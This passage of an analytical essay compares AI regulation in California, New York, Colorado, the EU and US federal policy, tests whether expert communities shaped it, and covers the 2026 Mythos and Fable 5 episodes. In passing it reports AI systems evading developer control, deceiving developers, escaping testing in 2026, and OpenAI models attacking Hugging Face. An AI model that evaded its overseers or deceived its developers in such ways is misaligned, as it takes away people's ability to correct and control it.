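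| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

SB 53 dropped the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and, late in the process, a plan for independent audits from 2030. It kept the community's account of the danger almost intact. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table, in a single incident, by one of three routes:

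1. giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
2. carrying out a cyber attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The first route is the misuse argument and the third is the loss-of-control argument. So the drafters had the pathogen chatbot in mind, and the law can apply before anyone dies. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it tests for such risks and what it will do about them. It must also summarise its assessment when it releases a model, but the law doesn't forbid the release. The law also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, which answers the objection that a chatbot may add little to what a good library offers.

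SB 53 does not cover a hiring tool, no matter how many women it rejects, because losing a job opportunity is neither a serious injury nor property damage.

Two weaknesses became clear in 2026. The first is in the definition of incidents, which developers must normally report to the state within 15 days. The statute counts loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It counts a model deceiving its developer only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That is presumably why the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which caused no physical injuries.

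The second is the compute threshold. SB 53 counts compute from later training as well as the first run, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models still fall below the threshold, so they are not classed as frontier models in California. If one of them could guide the amateur, its developer would have far fewer obligations to the state than the drafters intended. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, so legislators will at least have a regular chance to fix this.

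### How New York's bill became more like California's

The RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53 because it would have banned some releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after its sponsors agreed to remove the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and bring most of the text close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

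In both states, the governor accepted this community's definition of the danger but refused to let the law bar a company from releasing a model. Transparency requirements also suited the largest developers, several of which had already promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

### Both frames in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and they added a separate part for general-purpose models. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, covers both uses and models.

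The part on uses follows the ethics researchers. It bans some practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work, and collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. It classes other uses as "high-risk", such as software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The maker of a hiring tool must check its training data for bias, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the tool, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation.

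The Act's part on general-purpose models follows the catastrophic-risk researchers, though its wording is broader. It defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the European market through their reach, or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses such a risk, and the Commission can designate other models. The maker of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

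Since "fundamental rights" includes freedom from discrimination, the ethics researchers might have gained a place in this part too. A recital, which is part of the preamble that guides interpretation, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks, next to weapons and loss of control. But the details were left to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies, academics and civil society. Their first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The final version, in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

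- CBRN weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories still have to consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but a company will probably spend most of its effort on the four it must always consider. This is the clearest case of one community's concept displacing another's in the same document. It happened in a technical phase that received much less publicity than the Act, and Cross expected experts to have more influence in such phases. The drafters may have acted partly for practical reasons, because the Act's rules on uses already dealt with discrimination.

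Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the developer of a chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with the model if the risk is higher. No American statute requires this. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. xAI, which sued Colorado over its AI discrimination law, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risks.

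The timetable widened the gap between the two frames. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with the Commission gaining the power to enforce those duties a year later. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments known as the digital omnibus because the technical standards companies needed were late. The rules for uses such as hiring will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028.

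The two cases therefore come out as follows:

| Law | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that helps make a pathogen | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Covered, with a duty to prevent discrimination | Not covered | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 | Covered, with notice, explanation and human review | Not covered | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Not covered | Covered above $10^{26}$ operations | In force since January 2026 |
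| EU AI Act | Covered as a high-risk use | Covered as a systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Hiring rules postponed to December 2027; systemic-risk rules in force |

Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the hiring tool in all three places. The AI laws were meant to help people find discrimination that they would otherwise struggle to prove, but in December 2026 none of the duties in the table that would do this for the hiring tool were in force.

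### Congress and the state laws

Congress has written the strategists' ideas into law mostly as spending. It passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 without having to define a dangerous AI system. The act provided about $39 billion in subsidies for making chips in the United States and barred recipients from expanding advanced production in China for ten years. The NSCAI had asked for a similar investment in 2021.

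Congress has passed no general law on discrimination by AI or on catastrophic risk, so states have passed their own AI laws. They had more than 131 by 2024, up from one in 2016, according to figures cited by Migineishvili and colleagues. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted, as part of a large budget bill, to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions.

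The proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws would have blocked Colorado's law and any successor to SB 1047, so ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers both opposed it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argued against it before a House subcommittee. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it too blunt and wanted a national transparency standard instead. EPIC records that 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's, and hundreds of legislators and public interest groups also opposed it. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it even though it would have blocked his own state's law.

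Supporters of the proposed ban on state AI rules argued that companies could not compete with China while obeying fifty sets of rules. This argument is stronger for rules on training frontier models than for rules on screening job applicants, which have little effect on competition with Chinese laboratories. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A compromise had collapsed shortly before, when Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support because she feared it would weaken laws protecting children and musicians. Neither group of researchers had made those concerns central to its case, so they deserve only part of the credit for the ban's removal.

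Trump tried again on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order used indirect methods. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also called for a proposal to Congress that would override state laws except in some areas, including child safety.

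The Colorado case appears to have been the first in which the federal government tried to invalidate a state AI law under this policy, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The White House had already published a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, and Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) treats the framework as part of the same campaign.

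A bipartisan draft followed around the first week of June. According to Pillsbury (2026), it would create a federal framework for AI and override certain state laws only temporarily. In July, another proposal from the administration still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

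These drafts strained the alliance that had defeated the moratorium. Catastrophic-risk researchers could benefit from a federal law because a few companies build the strongest models and one national standard could cover them all. Many would accept it in place of state laws if it were at least as strict as California's. AI ethics researchers have less reason to bargain, since the administration offering the deal regards their central concept as ideological and its federal law would probably remove state protections without replacing them. The strategists' position is less clear. Officials used their argument about the race to justify overriding the states, but a strategist who worries mainly about chips or stolen models has little reason to care about a hiring rule, and one who worries about accidents might want to keep SB 53.

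## Which risks do policy documents mention most, and does that match expert opinion?

Selected laws can make any of the three communities look dominant. Colorado's 2024 law suggests that the ethics researchers won, while California's SB 53 suggests that the catastrophic-risk researchers did. A count of all the documents is harder to bias, and *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes close to one for the US government. It compares the contents of 684 federal documents with the opinions of 272 experts. The documents' last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

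### What went into the count

The documents come from AGORA, an archive built by researchers at CSET and Purdue University. According to Arnold, Schiff and colleagues in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, it holds laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address AI. It excludes bills that mention AI only in passing and general laws that predate modern machine learning. For example, it leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include official guidance on applying that Act to AI.

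Leaving out older laws makes the federal government look less active on discrimination than it is, because civil rights law already applies to biased hiring software. General laws against hacking and biological weapons are missing too. Few older laws address loss of control, so the omission affects that risk less.

AGORA also splits long bills into separate entries, such as the annual defence act, which has one entry for each part that deals with AI. Hung and colleagues weighted every entry equally, so a narrow section of a defence bill counts as much as a major executive order. This probably helps explain why 415 of the 684 documents (61 percent) mention national security, and why 282 describe specific measures for it, more than for any other sector.

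The count also gives proposals, including bills that died in committee, the same weight as enacted texts, so the figures measure what officials and legislators wrote about, not what anyone is required to do.

### How a language model scored them

The scores come from a mapping project run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which sorts the archive by 24 categories of risk. Researchers had distilled these categories from 74 earlier lists. Each document gets one of three scores in each category:

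- 1 if it does not mention the risk;
- 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, without specific measures against it;
- 3 if it describes measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

According to CSET, the researchers chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do the scoring after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a very small sample for testing 24 categories, some of which rarely come up.

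The pilot study found that "governance failure", meaning that rules and oversight do not keep pace with AI, was among the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative withdrew that finding in an earlier version of its *AI Governance Map* because the model had misapplied the label, presumably by counting documents that set up oversight as documents about oversight failing. The scoring rules used by Hung and colleagues exclude such cases, yet the category still came second in their count, with 267 documents. The Initiative again lists it among the most covered risks in the map's current text, but warns that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents with governance-related language. A full validation study was still under way in 2026. The figure of 267 is therefore doubtful, and the other figures are better for comparing categories than as exact counts.

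### Discrimination, weapons and AI with its own goals

Hung and colleagues measured coverage in two ways. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of the documents mentioning it that describe specific measures, which earns a score of 3. Discrimination appears in 87 documents, a breadth of 12.7 percent, and 37 of those describe specific measures, a depth of 42.5 percent.

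| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with specific measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 | 38.1% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
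| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |

More documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, the risks in the misuse argument, than discrimination, the ethics researchers' main concept, but they cover the two in almost the same depth. Loss of control received much less attention. Only 10 documents in six years described specific measures against an AI system that pursues its own goals, though some of this concern may be counted under "dangerous capabilities", which includes deception and self-copying.

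The count for weapons may be wrong. In their appendix, Hung and colleagues swap the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories. If the counts are swapped too, weapons and cyberattacks appear in 160 documents, not 112. In either case, more documents mention them than mention discrimination.

None of the table's 24 categories covers the strategists' fear that a rival will get ahead. "Competitive dynamics" looks closest, but it is defined as a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, which is what critics of the race fear. The model may well have used this category for documents that simply urge America to beat China, which would explain why so many documents mention it and so few propose anything to reduce its dangers.

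### Measuring the gap by sector

Hung and colleagues also asked whether documents cover the parts of the economy that experts consider most exposed. Experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 to 5. For one risk and one sector, the attention divergence is

$$AD = \frac{v - 1}{4} - \frac{\text{documents that mention both the risk and the sector}}{\text{documents that mention the risk}}$$

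where $v$ is the experts' rating. The first term rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1, and the second is called the sector share.

Suppose experts rate hospitals 4.2 out of 5 for some risk, which becomes (4.2 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.8. If 30 of the 100 documents that mention the risk also mention hospitals, the sector share is 0.3. The divergence is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and a positive number means the sector gets less attention than expected from its rating.

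A second version also accounts for depth by replacing the sector share with the square root of the product of that share and an adjusted depth, which cannot fall below 0.1. If none of the 30 invented documents described any measures, coverage would be √(0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.17, and the divergence would rise to 0.63.

Finance has the widest gap in the real data when only breadth counts, and finance and health care have the widest when depth counts too. Experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, but only 20 percent of the documents on fraud mention it. That gives a divergence of 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. (If the fraud and weapons counts are switched, the 20 percent really describes documents about weapons, which have less reason to mention banks.)

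Hardly any sector could meet the formula's standard. A sector with the top rating has no gap only if every document on the risk mentions that sector, so a bill about scam calls to pensioners would widen the gap for banking if it didn't mention banks. Most gaps are therefore positive, and Hung and colleagues use them only to rank sectors. They also note that banks and hospitals are already covered by a lot of general regulation, which AGORA leaves out.

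### What the experts thought

The divergence formula compares sectors, so it can't be used to judge whether officials worried about the right risks. The experts' ratings of the risks themselves are more useful for that.

The expert estimates come from a Delphi survey, which puts the same questions to a panel several times and shows members one another's anonymous answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds, run from September to November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years for each risk they said they knew about. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

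The table shows how the federal documents cover the five risks that the experts rated most severe, and two others. The chances shown are for a future in which governments and companies carry on as they are.

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Breadth in federal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 16.4% |
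| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 36.7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.1% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 5.6% |
| Unfair discrimination | 3.44 or less | Over 5% | 12.7% |

Policy documents match expert opinion poorly. Federal documents mention security flaws in AI systems most, but these are not among the experts' top five risks. Concentration of power is in the top five, but only 21 documents mention it and only one describes specific measures. This is the widest gap in the table, and it concerns the ethics researchers' newer argument about the power of AI companies, which AI Now made its main subject in 2025, rather than their older one about bias. AI pursuing its own goals also gets much less attention than one would expect from the experts' estimate.

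These percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. The panel members also rated only their own subjects. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though their definition required about 800 million deaths. The order of the risks is more informative than the percentages, but the order of the top five is uncertain because their averages differ by only 0.05.

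The scale also made it hard for discrimination to score highly. A loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, but "apartheid-like conditions" counted only as severe, one level lower. Unequal treatment counted as catastrophic only if it amounted to systemic oppression across the world. One expert gave discrimination 70 points for substantial harm, 30 for severe harm and none for catastrophic harm. The same expert expected biased systems to affect millions of people, so the score doesn't mean the harm is small. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent for different kinds of harm.

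The panel had no single opinion that officials could match. When all the experts, whatever their field, could name three top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent.

The two studies are not independent, because Saeri and three other MIT researchers worked on both and both use the same 24 categories. Any risk missing from those categories, such as falling behind China, is missing from both sides of the comparison.

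### Did one community win?

The count gives little support to the claim that talk of rogue AI crowded out present harms, at least in federal documents. More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals, and nearly four times as many describe specific measures against discrimination. But Hung and colleagues do not break their figures down by year or by president, so the 87 documents on discrimination could include many that the Trump administration has since revoked, and the community that pushed for them may have lost most of what it gained.

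It is also hard to claim that the catastrophic-risk researchers won. Their argument about misuse is well represented in the documents, but their argument about loss of control barely appears. They cannot be credited with all 112 documents on weapons and cyberattacks either, because a defence committee would worry about AI-assisted hacking without their influence. The study also ends in January 2026, before that summer's escapes from testing and the orders and accord that followed.

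The strategists have the best case, since most of the documents mention national security. But part of that lead comes from how the archive divides defence bills, and an author can mention the military without accepting the argument about a race.

A document with a high score may also have little legal force. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a separate mapping of policies and risks in which only 2 percent of cells contained enforceable provisions, nearly all of them in two EU laws. The federal documents that scored 3 describe procedures, but many are bills that are not legally binding.

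Apart from the doubtful "governance failure", the most common subjects in the federal documents are security flaws and unreliable systems, which appear in 332 and 261 documents. Agencies already had staff and rules for insecure or faulty software, so they didn't need any of the three communities to discover these problems. Hung and colleagues observe that risks tend to get more attention when they fit an established regulatory category. Officials who wrote about AI may often have started from the risks their own offices already handled.

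## Did the experts change policy, or did politics choose its experts?

If officials often started from the risks their own offices already handled, the three communities may have told them little that they needed. Even when a law repeats an expert's definition almost word for word, the expert may have changed legislators' minds or may simply have been useful to people who had already made them up. These look alike from outside, but they predict different things about what comes before and after a decision. So do the other common explanations of AI policy. Five are worth testing:

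1. Persuasion. This is Haas's account, in which officials who don't understand a problem adopt the experts' analysis of it. The specific idea should appear in the experts' writing first, and officials should end up doing something they had not planned.
2. Selection. Officials decide what they want and then promote the experts who agree. The advice should change when the officials change, even if the evidence has not.
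3. Rivalry. Competition with China overrides other aims. Measures that hold China back should outlast a change of party, while measures that slow American companies should shrink or disappear.
4. Company interest. Firms support whichever frame costs them least. The final text should be cheaper to obey than the drafts.
5. Shock. An event forces officials to act. Policy should follow soon afterwards and deal with the particular danger that the event revealed.

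Both explanations can be true. Haas expected shocks to give experts an opening, so a crisis might explain when officials acted, and persuasion by experts might explain what they did. Some evidence from outside AI also supports the idea that politics selects its experts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Furnas and others, which found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties relied on largely different scientific papers. Only 5 percent of the papers were cited by both sides. This is roughly what we would expect if each party picked its own science, but it could also mean that the parties work on different problems.

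### From Mythos to the June order

The most recent test of these explanations began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology firms. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives. The government was then in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, so the company was hardly a favoured adviser.

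Kahn describes what followed as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. It did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, although OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute had both found that model almost as capable as Mythos.

Officials then spent weeks drafting an executive order that would set up a regular procedure, and argued about who should run it. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the job because its testing centre, then called CAISI, already evaluated models. The intelligence agencies wanted it too, and Bessent's Treasury was leading much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media, saying the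 president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

Pressure for testing also came from Trump's own supporters. In the week of the planned signing, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed an open letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter.

Trump postponed the ceremony on 21 May, when company executives were already travelling to Washington for it. Kahn reports that David Sacks, the former AI czar, had attended briefings on the order that week and indicated he wouldn't oppose it. Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like licensing in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Kahn also reports calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk denied having any influence and said Trump had spoken to him only after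 declining to sign. According to Semafor, the push against the order succeeded because it appealed to accelerationists on the vice president's staff and at the National Economic Council, whose director had talked about licences a week earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the order.

Trump gave reporters a strategist's reason. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want anything to get in the way of that lead.

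Trump signed the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. It cut the government's early access from the 90 days in the May draft to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found only one other notable change, the addition of the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought that Sacks had won the battle but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". If he was right, some of the best-connected people in the industry delayed the policy by twelve days and shortened the access period by two-thirds, but did not change its structure.

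The arrangement ran into trouble almost at once. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a related model with added safeguards. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around those safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to Cai and Haslett's Politico report *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026). Officials tried for about a day to convince Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

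They then turned to export controls, with a directive meant to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026), presumably because it could not reliably tell who was foreign. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

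Ten days after Trump ruled out licensing in the June order, his administration decided whether an American company could sell a model. Catastrophic-risk researchers had long wanted governments to be able to hold back a model with weak safeguards. The government did so with the strategists' tool, without a published test or standard. Adam Thierer, a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, suspected a different motive, saying in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The quick reversal counts against that explanation, but officials might still have been more patient with a company they liked.

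### Four episodes against five explanations

The table sets the explanations against this episode and three earlier ones.

| | Chip controls, October 2022 | Order 14110, October 2023 | SB 53, September 2025 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Good fit: the case for targeting hardware was in print first | Good fit for the definition of danger, weaker for the remedy | Good fit for the definition, poor for the remedy | Partial: an old proposal, cut down to cyber abilities |
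| Selection | Partial: the White House hired people who already favoured controls | Partial: outside drafters were former colleagues | Good fit: the governor chose new advisers after his veto | Weak: the warning came from a company the government was fighting |
| Rivalry | Strong fit | Partial: it supplied the legal basis | Poor fit | Good fit for the terms, poor for the order's existence |
| Company interest | Poor fit: chipmakers lost customers | Partial: reporting was cheaper than licensing | Strong fit for what legislators removed | Mixed: companies lobbied on both sides |
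| Shock | Poor fit: no crisis came first | Good fit: ChatGPT | Poor fit | Strong fit: Mythos |

Rivalry explains why the Biden administration wanted to hold China back, but the administration had wanted that before October 2022 and could have tried many other measures. Rivalry doesn't explain why it chose to target chips and the machines that make them, and experts had published the argument for doing so before the government acted. But Saif Khan had already made the case for controls when the National Security Council hired him, so the administration may have chosen him for his views. Most likely, officials already had the aim and looked for people with a method. Haas's theory allows for this kind of influence, but it is more modest than changing what a government wants.

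Order 14110 came eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and its drafters described misuse and loss of control much as catastrophic-risk researchers did. Those researchers had asked for models to be licensed, but Biden required reports instead. Company interest doesn't fully explain the difference, since OpenAI's chief executive had asked senators for licensing that spring. Biden may also have had no law that let him license models.

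The revocation of Biden's executive order on AI is better evidence than its signing that politics chose the experts. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Nothing had happened to make the models look less dangerous, but the new officials preferred different experts.

SB 53, the California bill that Newsom signed, lacked the strictest duties of the one he had vetoed, as we would expect if company interests shaped policy. He also chose an opponent of the first bill to help lead his advisory group, which fits the view that politicians select their experts. Neither explanation accounts for why SB 53 covers models that evade their developers' control. Having no law would have cost companies least, and OpenAI opposed this bill at the time. Persuasion by experts explains the bill's definition of risk much better than its duties. Rivalry with China explains little here, because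 Congress had just rejected a proposal to block such state laws for the sake of competing with China.

The shock explains the timing and much of the content of Order 14409. The administration had spent a year removing rules, but it reversed course within two months of Mythos and wrote a category covering only the ability that Mythos had shown. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". But the shock alone does not explain why officials chose government testing of the strongest models before release, when they could have relied on the bank meeting and patched software. Catastrophic-risk researchers had proposed such testing three years earlier, and CAISI was already doing it on a small scale.

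The political selection of experts mattered more here than the table shows. The drafting took place after Sacks left his post in late March, and one call from him helped stop the signing. The administration might have responded to Mythos differently if he had still been in office.

Somebody acted in all four episodes, so these cases make expert persuasion look more effective than it is. A fuller test would include failed proposals, such as the bill to pause federal use of face recognition, which failed even though the experts' evidence was good and members of both parties had accepted it.

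### What companies want from regulation

Researchers have studied company interest more than the other alternatives to Haas's theory. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews held in January and February 2024. The researchers spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American, and approached nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each person a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

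They used a strict definition of regulatory capture, in which a policy must harm the public interest because of industry influence. A company that successfully lobbies for a good rule doesn't meet this definition, and neither does one that benefits from an official's own mistake.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, people named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information officials receive in 9. Yet most interviewees did not think companies had captured American policy at that point. Most worried about weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory of capture, big firms ask for heavy regulation to keep small ones out. Critics of Altman's request for licences had that theory in mind.

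The numbers show which channels people recognised on a list. They don't measure how well each one works. The lead researcher was also a fellow at RAND, and Politico had reported RAND's part in drafting Biden's order the month before the interviews began.

Other writers have also doubted the classic theory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulations instead of seeking new barriers to entry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes the problem to officials who know they lack expertise and turn to those who have it, which in AI are mostly the dominant companies. Haas's account also starts with officials seeking expert advice, but here the advisers have a stake in the policy.

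Birhane, Angius and colleagues published a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, in June 2026. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common kinds were attempts to shape how people talk about AI and attempts to get around existing law. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. So companies use the strategists' frame when it suits them. The researchers note that they did not measure how much capture occurs. News coverage is a poor guide to that anyway, because reporters write about conflicts and not about quiet meetings.

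Birhane and colleagues also give a different account of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, in which the drafters diluted the text at each stage, with industry taking part, until the protections for human rights became optional. This could mean that catastrophic-risk researchers won an argument with ethics researchers, or equally that companies preferred risks they can test for in a laboratory to a duty that might apply in every school and bank using their product. Both explanations fit the text, and only the drafters' records could distinguish between them.

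Companies had the money to try to influence policy. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than 35 million euros on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns against corporate power. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports that the academics Oleart and Flores Moleón argue companies are also becoming partners in implementing the laws meant to govern them.

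An American agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite public comments and consider them. One theory of regulatory capture is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues tested this with 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract every source the commenters cited.

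In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every group except private individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. When businesses cited their own work, 64 percent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

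Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. This is persuasive for comments, but citations may miss what makes companies influential. An engineer can tell an agency what an unreleased model can do without citing anything, and no university can contradict the claim. Companies can also lobby, testify and, as the events of 21 May showed, phone the president.

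Their review of earlier work includes a warning that a citation in a policy document doesn't prove the cited expert influenced the policy. A researcher named Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, apparently to protect themselves in court.

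### Did competition with China defeat the safety movement?

Kalish's *Existential Risk* (2025), a thesis at the College of William & Mary, defends the rivalry explanation. It compares the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 and asks why a transnational coalition of AI safety researchers and advocates failed to win lasting influence. Kalish finds that the coalition had many features of an epistemic community, so weakness as a community does not explain the failure.

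In the United States, the Biden administration was receptive at first, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a return to strategic thinking then pushed safety aside. In China, the state backed ethical principles for AI and gave experts a place in its institutions, but its policy put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that governments can sideline even a robust expert community when its aims conflict with their ideas of power and technological dominance.

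The comparison makes sense because the two political systems are very different, so if experts disappoint in both, the cause is probably something the countries share. Rivalry is an obvious candidate, but both countries also have large AI industries and leaders who expect economic growth from them, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these from those of rivalry. A third case where the race matters less would help. Britain and the EU are rough examples, and catastrophic-risk ideas have lasted better there, in the British institute's alignment work and the EU's Code of Practice, which supports Kalish.

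Experts in China now seem to have had more influence than the thesis suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety body, CnAISDA, to worries among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures then attended the Bletchley summit and signed the extinction statement, which made the subject respectable at home, and a group with international connections built an organisation that could join discussions abroad. Almost every step fits Haas's account of how expert communities influence policy. The experts gained an institution, but the government still ranked safety below economic growth.

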